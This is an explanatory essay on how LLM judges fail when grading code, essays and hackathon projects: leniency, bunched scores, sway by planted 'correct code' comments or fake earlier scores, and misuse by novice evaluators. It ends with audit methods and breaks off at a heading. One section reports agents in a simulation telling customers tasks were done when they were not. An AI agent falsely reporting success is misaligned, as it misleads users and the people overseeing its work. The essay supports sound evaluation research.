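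Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program and the test results, which it could use to check the comments. The prompt's instructions were to find the student's mistakes, compare the two programs, and then classify each comment as valid or invalid with a brief analysis.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. The 14 judges unanimously accepted 58% of the valid comments but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones. Every judge accepted the same invalid comments in more than a quarter of cases. According to AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, a high place in popular chatbot rankings did not predict good judging.

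The judges usually overestimated the share of valid comments, but the largest single error went the other way. The experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. (The researchers also tested voting rules and a regression to correct such estimates.)

Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias". It is consistent with credulity, since the judges mostly accepted what the comments asserted. But deciding whether a comment is right can require careful reasoning about what the student's program does, so some judges may have checked the comments and still got them wrong. The prompt also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges more likely to accept them, although it included a warning that some might be invalid.

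### Why high accuracy hides the fault

A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% has a = 0.75 and b = 0.21 in the straight-line model, so the share of items it accepts is

0.75 + 0.21 × the share that are valid

A pool of work that is 92.5% valid, like the Singapore comments, comes out at 94%. The estimate gets much worse as the work gets weaker:

| Share truly valid | Share the judge accepts | Error in points |
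|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 |
| 70% | 89.7% | +19.7 |
| 40% | 83.4% | +43.4 |
| 0% | 75.0% | +75.0 |

The judge compresses differences here too, placing the pools that are 92.5% and 40% valid only 11 points apart.

On the pool where 92.5% of items are valid, the judge gives the right verdict on 90.7% of items, less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Out of every 1,000 items, it rejects 37 valid ones and only 19 invalid ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes.

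Out of every 100 items in the 40% pool, the judge accepts about 38 valid ones and 45 invalid ones, so an accepted item is more likely to be invalid than valid. An organiser who tested this judge on strong projects and then used it on weak ones could not have predicted this from its accuracy in the test.

The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same across pools. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may vary with the difficulty of the problem and the type of error. Weak work may contain more obvious faults, which would make it easier for the judge to reject. But even if the judge's true negative rate rose to 60% on the weak pool, it would still accept 62% of items when only 40% were valid.

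### Do newer judges reject more?

The Singapore study covers one task, and most of its judges are now old. Studies with other tasks or newer models give very different rates:

| Judge and task | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most Singapore judges, comments on student code | above 96% | below 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comments on student code | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, short programs (HumanEval) | 74% | 98% |
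| Claude Sonnet 4.5, short programs (HumanEval) | 74% | 98% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, algorithms (QuixBugs) | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, numbers in AI-written papers | 95% | 64% |

The rates for short programs and algorithms come from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). They paired a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 programming tasks, and asked five models, which could not run any code, whether each program met its written requirement. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

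GPT-4o was also one of the Singapore judges, so its age can't explain the difference. The results may differ because the Singapore judges assessed fluent explanations of code, while Jin and Chen's judges assessed the code itself, with nobody vouching for it. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and neither study tests this explanation.

A judge can have a high true negative rate simply because it rejects nearly everything. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain and fix any fault as well as judge the code, it rejected every buggy HumanEval program and 73% of the correct ones. Its b fell from 0.71 to 0.27. In 48% of all wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the judges claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. A judge that reads code without running it can therefore add unchecked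 claims of its own.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in the table, on research papers that AI agents had written after running experiments. Human annotators first tried to trace numbers in the papers to the agents' result files. Claude then received the same passages and the three best-matching entries from those files. It accepted 95% of the numbers that the annotators could trace to the right result, and 19 of the 53 that they could not.

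All 19 were numbers that appeared in the files but measured something other than what was claimed, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate or a baseline's result credited to the new method. Claude accepted none of the six numbers that the annotators couldn't find in the files. It seems to have checked that a number existed more reliably than it checked what the number measured.

These rates are far better than those of most of the Singapore judges, but they don't remove the problem with weak work. A judge that accepts 95% of valid outputs and rejects 64% of invalid ones would still pass about 60% of a pool in which only 40% are valid.

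Other 2026 results are just as mixed:

- In *Delulu* (2026), judges assessed pairs of code snippets, one correct and one containing invented code. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, got both right in 56% to 90% of pairs, and GLM-4.7 fell as low as 17%. Nobody had yet run the code to confirm the labels, so these figures may understate the judges' ability.
- In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. ChatGPT did the opposite.
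- The judge in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compared reported security flaws with evidence about known ones. It agreed with experts on 48 of 50 findings, and the researchers found only one false acceptance in the whole evaluation.

The security judge had what amounts to a reference answer, and good references also improved judges' accuracy in the earlier studies.

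### Changing the claim but not the work

The most direct evidence of credulity comes from experiments that keep the work the same and change a statement about it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems in five languages and removed all the comments. They then added details that don't affect what a program does, such as a comment reading "correct code".

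Every judge changed some of its verdicts. The "correct code" comment generally made judges accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. A comment crediting an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect, while one suggesting that a beginner wrote the code made judges more likely to reject it. When a comment described the wrong task, judges often rejected correct programs. Random variable names and unused functions also affected the verdicts.

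The programs behaved identically with and without the added details, so a difficult bug can't explain the change in verdicts. Telling the judges to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. The judges were mostly models from 2024, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that cues of authority and sentiment still affect five judges from 2026. By contrast, their bias towards answers in a particular position has almost disappeared.

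A false statement can also lower scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text.

Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. Scores fell least for code reviews, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

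A real earlier score would be some evidence of quality, so using it isn't always a mistake. But in selected cases that were examined more closely, once the prompt included an earlier failing score, its exact value made little difference. A judge that used the score as evidence should react more strongly to a 0.5 than to a 3.5. The prompt also added an attempt number, so the effect may not come from the score alone. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would make judges more generous.

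In a separate test on company data with human labels, showing the judge a wrong earlier label made it switch to that label in about 10% of the cases it had otherwise classified correctly. If an organiser shows the judge a project's score from last year or another judge's verdict, the new verdict may therefore partly reflect the earlier one.

### When an agent says that the job is done

A software agent that finishes a task usually reports that it has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents in a simulation where the database shows whether the agent did what it said. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by telling the customer that the job was done. For example, an agent might announce a refund that did not appear in the database.

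Five judges read transcripts of runs in which the agent falsely reported success and of runs that succeeded, and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured how well they told the two apart using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result from any judge and prompt was 0.64, so the judges could barely distinguish a false report of success from a true one.

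Advani attributes this to the agents' confident final messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated completeness 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with such messages than for runs where the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure.

Removing the final message also helped less than this explanation suggests. It raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't solve the problem either, and Claude scored 0.63. The judges were probably also bad at following what the agent had done in the database.

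The paper reports a similar failure on a second benchmark, where the judges scored at most 0.54, but that result is hard to interpret because both groups of runs being compared had failed. A judge that confidently marked every run as incomplete would have been right each time and still scored 0.5.

### When the judge could check but relies on a record

A judge may have the evidence it needs and still rely on someone else's statement. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer standards sometimes replace. The judges had to spot answers that cited a standard that had already been replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements.

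The researchers deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The judges caught these errors much less often when they had the record than when they had only the texts:

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Same record, labelled unverified | Same record, with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
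| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini had worked out 23 of the replacements from the texts, so a lack of ability can't explain why it caught only one when given the record. It passed the other 23 answers without mentioning that the record conflicted with the texts. When the researchers gave the judges a way to report such conflicts, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, so the reply format partly explains why it hadn't reported them before. The other judges rarely or never used that option.

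A true record could also mislead. When the record correctly read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6 of the 24 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

Trusting the record made sense when it was complete, since the judges then caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations and raised fewer false alarms about standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. Labelling the incomplete record as unverified restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 10 of 48 updated standards when the incomplete record was labelled, 8 when it had only the texts, and none when the record was unlabelled. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing the two sources better.

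In the study of earlier scores, by contrast, telling the judge to disregard them did not reduce their overall effect on its scoring. The results may differ because a judge that ignores the record can still compare two dated documents, but has nothing as definite to rely on when told to ignore an earlier score. Neither study tests this explanation.

A strict judge may also check only a few of a paper's claims. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra passed only 21 of 135 AI-written papers for research integrity. But its rubric averaged only 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers to their source, so the judge looked mainly at headline results.

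The judge rated the agent Opus 5.5's papers highly, although an automatic checker could trace only 14% of the numbers in them. The checker misses about two-thirds of traceable numbers, so many of the untraced ones may be traceable too. But it traced 76% of the numbers in papers by another agent, Astra 6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the others, though they haven't confirmed this.

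### When the judge has no way to check

A better model may help very little if the judge can't see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested three judges on 1,100 claims about source documents. Without the documents, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, not much better than guessing. With the documents, it rose to between 0.775 and 0.795. The cheapest judge did better with the documents than the most expensive judge did without them, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much.

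In one example, an assistant had three passages from which to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It said the passages did not give the cost, but one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it caught the error. The judge could not have detected the mistake from the answer's wording alone, which sounded careful.

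A judge without evidence can also reject correct claims. On the 1,100 claims, the judges wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims when they didn't have the documents and 15% when they did. On news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. Without the article, it also flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences, but this true negative rate was high because it flagged most sentences, whether or not they were correct.

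A judge that sees only Pantry's description could therefore accept the team's claim that the app works when it doesn't, or reject the claim when the app does work.

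## Whether inexperienced evaluators are harmed most

Someone usually sees the judge's score before it counts, and that person can correct it. At the hackathon this might be an experienced evaluator or a volunteer who has never judged a project. The argument that novices suffer most from a faulty judge has five premises:

1. Novices rely on the judge more.
2. They notice fewer of its errors.
3. When the judge gives many projects the same score, novices have no ranking of their own to fall back on.
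4. Fluent reasons convince them more easily that a wrong score is right.
5. They write vaguer rubrics and prompts, so their judge is worse to begin with.

*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion piece in Breakthrough Journal, argues that experts keep the skills they need to detect errors, which limits the danger of trusting a machine too readily. Other users see a fluent, confident answer and have no independent way to tell whether it is correct.

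### Two meanings of harm

Suppose an evaluator's final score is a mixture of their own score and the judge's:

final score = (1 − w) × own score + w × judge's score

The weight w measures how much the evaluator relies on the judge. The judge gave Pantry a 6 and the panel gave it a 2. With made-up values for the two evaluators, the result is:

| Evaluator | Own score | w | Final score | Error alone | Error with the judge |
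|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Novice | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The novice ends up with the larger error, but the judge added 0.9 points to the experienced evaluator's error and only 0.7 to the novice's. The judge moves a score by w × (judge's score − own score), so even heavy reliance on it adds little error if the novice's own score was already close to the judge's. Heavy reliance can also reduce the error, since if the judge had given Pantry a 3, the novice's error would have fallen from 3 points to 1.6.

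The five premises mostly support the claim that novices end up with the worst scores, but they don't show whether the judge makes novices worse than they would have been without it.

### Who relies on the judge more

The most relevant comparison of experts and non-experts comes from a contest much like the hackathon. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health contest run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 72 experts were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the 156 non-experts were students or recent graduates. They marked each entry pass or fail, with a countdown of two and a half minutes. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the recommendation with written reasons.

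In the overall pass rate, the advice had about the same effect on experts and non-experts. But this is a poor test of reliance. A group that follows GPT-4 more closely will pass more of the entries it recommends and fail more of the ones it rejects, and the two effects can cancel out. The paper's separate estimates for each type of recommendation avoid this problem. They show how many percentage points the advice added to the pass rate, or took from it:

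| GPT-4's recommendation | Reasons shown? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No | +7 | +14 |
| Pass | Yes | +3 | +16 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | No | −19 | −23 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | Yes | −16 | −25 |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | No | −12 | −23 |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | Yes | −27 | −34 |

The non-experts moved further towards GPT-4's recommendation than the experts did in all six rows, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave reasons. This modestly supports the first premise. The experts also had ties to MIT Solve, so they may have relied on GPT-4 less because they knew what the organisation wanted, rather than because they were better at judging health projects.

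Dratsch and colleagues found a larger difference in a 2023 mammography experiment that did not involve language models. Radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group gave the right rating about 20% of the time, compared with about 46% for the most experienced. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. So experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

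In other work, experience gave no protection. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

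### Teachers and deliberately wrong scores

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether experienced graders correct a wrong score. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years of experience. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which a randomly assigned label attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct.

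The suggested score was always wrong. For some teachers the work deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh, and for others it deserved a 2, so the 5 was generous. The teachers then gave their own score. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 points away from the fair score:

| Suggested score | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
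| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted difference accounts for teachers' characteristics, such as age and subject. Teachers corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI, leaving a gap 22% larger. The label made no significant difference for generous scores.

The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that people defer specially to an AI that gives generous scores. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because the interval for generous scores includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. The result matters more for severe judges, which were common in the essay studies. A teacher who would correct a colleague's harsh mark may let the same mark stand when it comes from a language model.

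Under both labels, the teachers' scores were further from the fair score when the suggestion was generous. The suggested 5 may have pulled their scores up, or the teachers may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every teacher saw a suggested score.

The effect of the AI label also did not vary significantly with years of teaching, but the study had no untrained graders to compare the teachers with. For harsh scores, the effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology. It was close to zero in each opposite group. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some of the estimates overlap.

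The checklist also made the fair score easy to work out, so the experiment mainly tested whether teachers were willing to overrule a score. It was a much weaker test of the second premise, which is about noticing an error. Expertise should matter more when the grader has to find the faults without help.

### Errors that a novice can see

Some errors are obvious without much expertise. *Can you find the AI howler?* describes early trials of AI marking by No More Marking, a company that sells a service for comparing pieces of writing. In a significant minority of cases, the model disagreed with the average mark from a large group of teachers. The article shows two examples in which the model preferred the wrong piece, and every reviewer who saw the pieces side by side agreed with the teachers. The company chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how many errors are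 this easy to spot.

Teaching assistants, who are often fairly new to grading, sometimes overrule a model. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a tool that suggests rubric judgments and feedback on student essays. The assistants agreed with 88% of its judgments and corrected the other 12%. In a randomised trial with 354 students, those who received the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better than those who received only human feedback. But the 88% could include many wrong judgments that the assistants missed, and we can't tell from that figure whether experienced instructors would have caught more.

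### Reasons that sound right

Written reasons can make people follow a recommendation more closely. When GPT-4 failed a contest entry on a matter of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, the recommendation alone cut the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons cut it by 32. For factual criteria, such as whether the team had a prototype, the reasons made no clear difference.

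On matters of opinion, the reasons increased the cut by about 14 points for experts and 11 for non-experts. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on a factual criterion, adding reasons moved non-experts slightly closer to the recommendation and experts slightly further from it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only for passes, and this result comes closest to supporting the claim that a generous verdict with a fluent explanation misleads novices in particular.

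The experiment falls short of showing that lenient AI judges harm inexperienced evaluators most, because GPT-4 was a strict judge in it. GPT-4 recommended passing 42% of the entries, while screeners without AI passed 68%. Those screeners also passed 78% of the entries that GPT-4 recommended, so many of its recommendations were probably not mistakes caused by leniency.

Following the reasons did not lead to better decisions. A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of advice improved on human screening, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the latest version finds that recommendations improve decisions only when they come without reasons. The reasons made screeners less likely to overrule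 GPT-4 when it was wrong, and the screeners rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

Other experiments are consistent with this, though they don't single out novices. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers. Seeing the AI's reasoning raised their trust in it, but they made less use of their own knowledge that the AI lacked. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that more persuasive explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy, though an exploratory analysis suggested that they may have made it harder to tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

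### Tied projects

When a judge's scores are bunched, the evaluator has to decide more of the comparisons, and a lack of expertise could do the most harm there. Suppose a judge puts 50% of pairs of projects in the right order and 10% in the wrong order, and ties the other 40%. An expert who picks the better project in 80% of the tied pairs gets 82% of all pairs right (50 + 0.8 × 40). A novice who does so in 55% of them gets 72% right. If the judge tied only 10% of pairs, the gap between the two would be 2.5 points instead of 10.

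The calculation assumes that experts are better at breaking ties. In the MIT Solve experiment, experts decided more consistently than non-experts, both without AI and when they saw only a recommendation. This suggests that they applied a steadier standard, though consistent decisions can still be wrong. Experience may not help when the criterion is vague. The two experienced raters who judged hackathon projects for novelty barely agreed with each other.

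### Vague rubrics

The fifth premise is plausible because a vague scale can bunch a judge's scores, as it did when GPT-5-mini rated online workers. But a novice can't necessarily fix this by writing more. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric. Giving the model a single rubric in one call usually worked best. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria did worse, and having a language model rewrite it in more detail increased every model's error on a test of harmful replies.

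These results show that adding detail to a usable rubric can make grading worse, but not that a vague rubric is harmless. The essay rubric, for example, was an established six-level guide for scoring a standardised test. A first-time organiser who asks for an "impact" score without defining it has a much weaker rubric. The RAND study did not compare novices' rubrics with experts', so the fifth premise remains mostly a guess about what novices write.

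### A novice alone or a judge alone

The same report has the most direct evidence that a novice could benefit from a judge. In a small pilot, three administrative assistants with no advanced writing expertise each graded 47 school essays after some training. Three research assistants, who had taken no more than introductory college biology, each graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions. GPT-4.1 graded the same work with the same rubrics, and expert scores served as the reference.

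With errors adjusted for the length of each scoring scale, the non-experts' average error on the essays was 16%, and GPT-4.1's was 3 percentage points lower. On the biology answers, the non-experts' average error was 14%, and GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

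The pilot had only three people per task, too few to show much about non-experts in general. It also compared people and a model working separately, and did not test what happens when a novice uses the judge's score. Still, if a volunteer's scores are further from the experts' than the judge's are, relying on the judge will usually bring them closer, even if the judge has clear faults.

A judge that compresses its scores is least accurate on very weak and very strong work, so a smaller average error doesn't guarantee better grading of every kind of work. If most of the hackathon's entries are weak, a volunteer with a larger average error on ordinary work might still judge them better than the model does.

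Experts can also lose accuracy by relying on a machine too little. In an experiment with professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that they gave AI predictions too little weight to get the full benefit of them. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of whether a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Distrusting the machine protects experts from a bad judge but makes them less accurate when the judge is good.

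None of these studies can show whether a lenient judge harms novices most. That would require novices and experts to grade the same weak work, some with a lenient judge, some with an accurate one and some with none. Goulas and colleagues varied the direction of the error but tested only working teachers. Lane and colleagues compared two levels of expertise but used only one judge, which was strict. Dev and colleagues tested non-experts without a judge's help.

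The claim therefore rests on inference. Novices using a lenient judge seem likely to end up with less accurate scores than experts using one, since they start with less accurate scores and probably rely on the judge at least as much. It is much less clear whether the judge harms novices more than it harms experts.

### What a novice can check

A volunteer can write down a score before looking at the judge's. A large gap between the two scores shows that a project needs a second look, though not which score is right. Several of the MIT Solve screeners suggested scoring first in interviews, although it would take them more time. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on Duolingo's English test in which human review could amplify an AI's false signals. Changing how reviewers worked with the system helped them judge independently again.

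The volunteer can check some of the judge's work just by reading carefully. If the judge's written reasons list a serious fault for which the rubric caps the score, the volunteer can see whether the score is within the cap. If the judge credits Pantry with a working app, the volunteer can look for the evidence or, better still, ask the team for a link and upload a photo of their own fridge. If the app is only a set of mocked-up screens, that test will quickly show it.

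The volunteer can also count how many projects received each score. If 150 of the 200 got a 6 or a 7, the scores do little to separate those projects, whether the judge is compressing its scores or the projects really are similar. Comparing a few tied projects side by side may reveal differences that the scores don't show. The volunteer can also include some projects from the top and bottom of the list, since an obvious ranking mistake is easier to see in a direct comparison.

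Running the judge several times is another check that requires no knowledge of the subject. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) uses the consistency of repeated grades to decide which ones a person should review. This finds scores that vary between runs, but not errors that the judge repeats. In the UK university study, the models usually gave an assignment the same degree class on every run but marked the best work about 12 points too low. To find such errors, the volunteer needs reliable human scores for at least a few of the projects.

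## How to test a judge for these faults

Evaluators usually test a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, sets a threshold of 0.80 for this correlation and then applies a further test of agreement. The formula is

r = Σ (J − mean J)(Q − mean Q) ÷ √[Σ (J − mean J)² × Σ (Q − mean Q)²]

Correlation uses each score only as a distance from the average score given by the same grader. If a judge adds 2 points to every project, its average also rises by 2, so the correlation stays the same. Halving the distances doesn't change it either, because correlation divides them by the spread of the scores, which also halves. A high correlation is therefore compatible with any amount of leniency, and with severe compression if there is little noise.

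In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the twelve judges differed greatly in severity, but their correlations on the Brazilian essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Weighted kappa, another common measure, falls when a judge is lenient or harsh, but it also reflects every other kind of disagreement. Nova 2 Lite had a lower kappa than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.33 compared with 0.36), even though it was only 23 points too harsh and Claude Opus 4.5 was 127 points too harsh.

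### An audit of ten projects

A better test measures each fault separately. Suppose the organisers choose ten projects, and the experienced panel tries out and scores each one. These ten form an anchor set, a small set of human-scored submissions for testing the judge. The set should include weak, average and strong projects, and the organisers should choose them without looking at the judge's scores. The checklist by Chehbouni and colleagues also covers whether the test set includes hard cases.

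All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Project | Panel (Q) | Judge (J) | J − Q | Does the app work? (panel) | Does the app work? (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 6 | +4 | No | Yes |
| A | 3 | 5 | +2 | No | No |
| B | 3 | 6 | +3 | No | Yes |
| C | 4 | 6 | +2 | No | Yes |
| D | 5 | 7 | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 5 | 6 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 6 | 7 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| G | 7 | 7 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
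| Chorus | 7 | 7 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| H | 8 | 8 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The correlation is 0.85, so this judge would pass the 0.80 threshold.

The **mean signed error**, the average of J − Q, measures leniency. Here the errors on ten projects add up to 15, so the judge is lenient by an average of 1.5 points. With only ten projects, this is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The overall average also doesn't show that the judge scored the four weakest projects 2.75 points too high on average and the three strongest exactly right.

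**Slope and spread.** The slope of the judge's scores against the panel's is

b = Σ (J − mean J)(Q − mean Q) ÷ Σ (Q − mean Q)²

The slope is 13 ÷ 36, or 0.36, so a project that is one point better gets only about a third of a point more. A low slope can come from bunched scores or from disagreement about which projects are better. To find out which, the organisers divide the standard deviation of the judge's scores (0.85) by that of the panel's (2.0). The ratio is about 0.42 and the correlation is high, so this judge ranks the projects well but bunches its scores.

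Errors in the panel's scores also lower the slope. If only 80% of the variation in those scores reflected real differences in quality, the corrected slope would be 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45, which is still far below 1.

**Ties and use of the scale.** The ten projects form 45 pairs. The judge gave both projects the same score in 12 pairs (27%), and the panel did so in 3. The judge used four of the ten possible scores, and the panel used seven. Of the 42 pairs that the panel separated, the judge put 30 in the right order, put 1 in the wrong order and tied 11. Most of its failures to match the panel's order were therefore ties, which the organisers could try to break by comparing the projects directly.

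This check needs no human scores, so it can cover all 200 projects. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* applied it to five judges of a dental hygiene coach, a small language model that gives students feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of six batches. Gemma 4 and Granite 4.2 each gave more than 80% of answers the top score for correctness, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 29%. No expert had graded the answers, so the correct share is unknown. The paper also warns that ties raise the rate of exact agreement between judges and lower their rank correlation, so both figures can mislead when most scores are the same.

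**True negative rate.** The panel found that four apps did not work, and the judge rejected only one of them, a true negative rate of 25%. It accepted all six working apps. Four broken apps are far too few to estimate this rate well, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The organisers need more apps they know are broken, and can make some by disabling a feature. If a judge makes no mistakes on n items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 10% for 30 items.

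The organisers run the judge three times. Eight projects get the same score every time, and two move by a point in one run. The judge is too lenient by 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4 points in the three runs, so the leniency is not limited to one run. Pantry gets a 6 each time, so averaging the runs would not correct its score.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that gives every project a 7 always matches itself on repeat runs and agrees completely with any other judge that does the same, but its scores contain no information about the projects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a less extreme version of this in real judges, whose self-agreement across repeated runs could exceed 0.95 even when the order of the answers strongly biased their choices.

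The usual formula for consistency over k runs shows why:

consistency = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + run-to-run variance ÷ k)

The formula for consistency between runs has no term for leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes 8% of the total variation in scores to differences between runs and 17% to differences in severity between judges. With the audit's average figures, consistency is already just under 0.9 for a single run, whether the judge is 30 points too generous or 189 too harsh. Consistency also depends partly on temperature. The chosen temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, but changing it to zero moved average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

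Agreement between a judge and a human, or between two judges, can be misleading for another reason. If one answer is very common, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that says every app works, the 90% agreement with the panel is no more than chance would produce, so kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found real cases in which judges' verdicts overlapped heavily but chance-corrected agreement was close to zero or negative, and recommended reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

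Some reliability statistics depend more on the work being graded than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were generous.

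Zhu then calculated KR-20, a statistic that measures how strongly the ten verdicts on an answer tend to go together. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same, so 0.522 does not show that the judge is unreliable. In a simulation with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.

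### Planted controls

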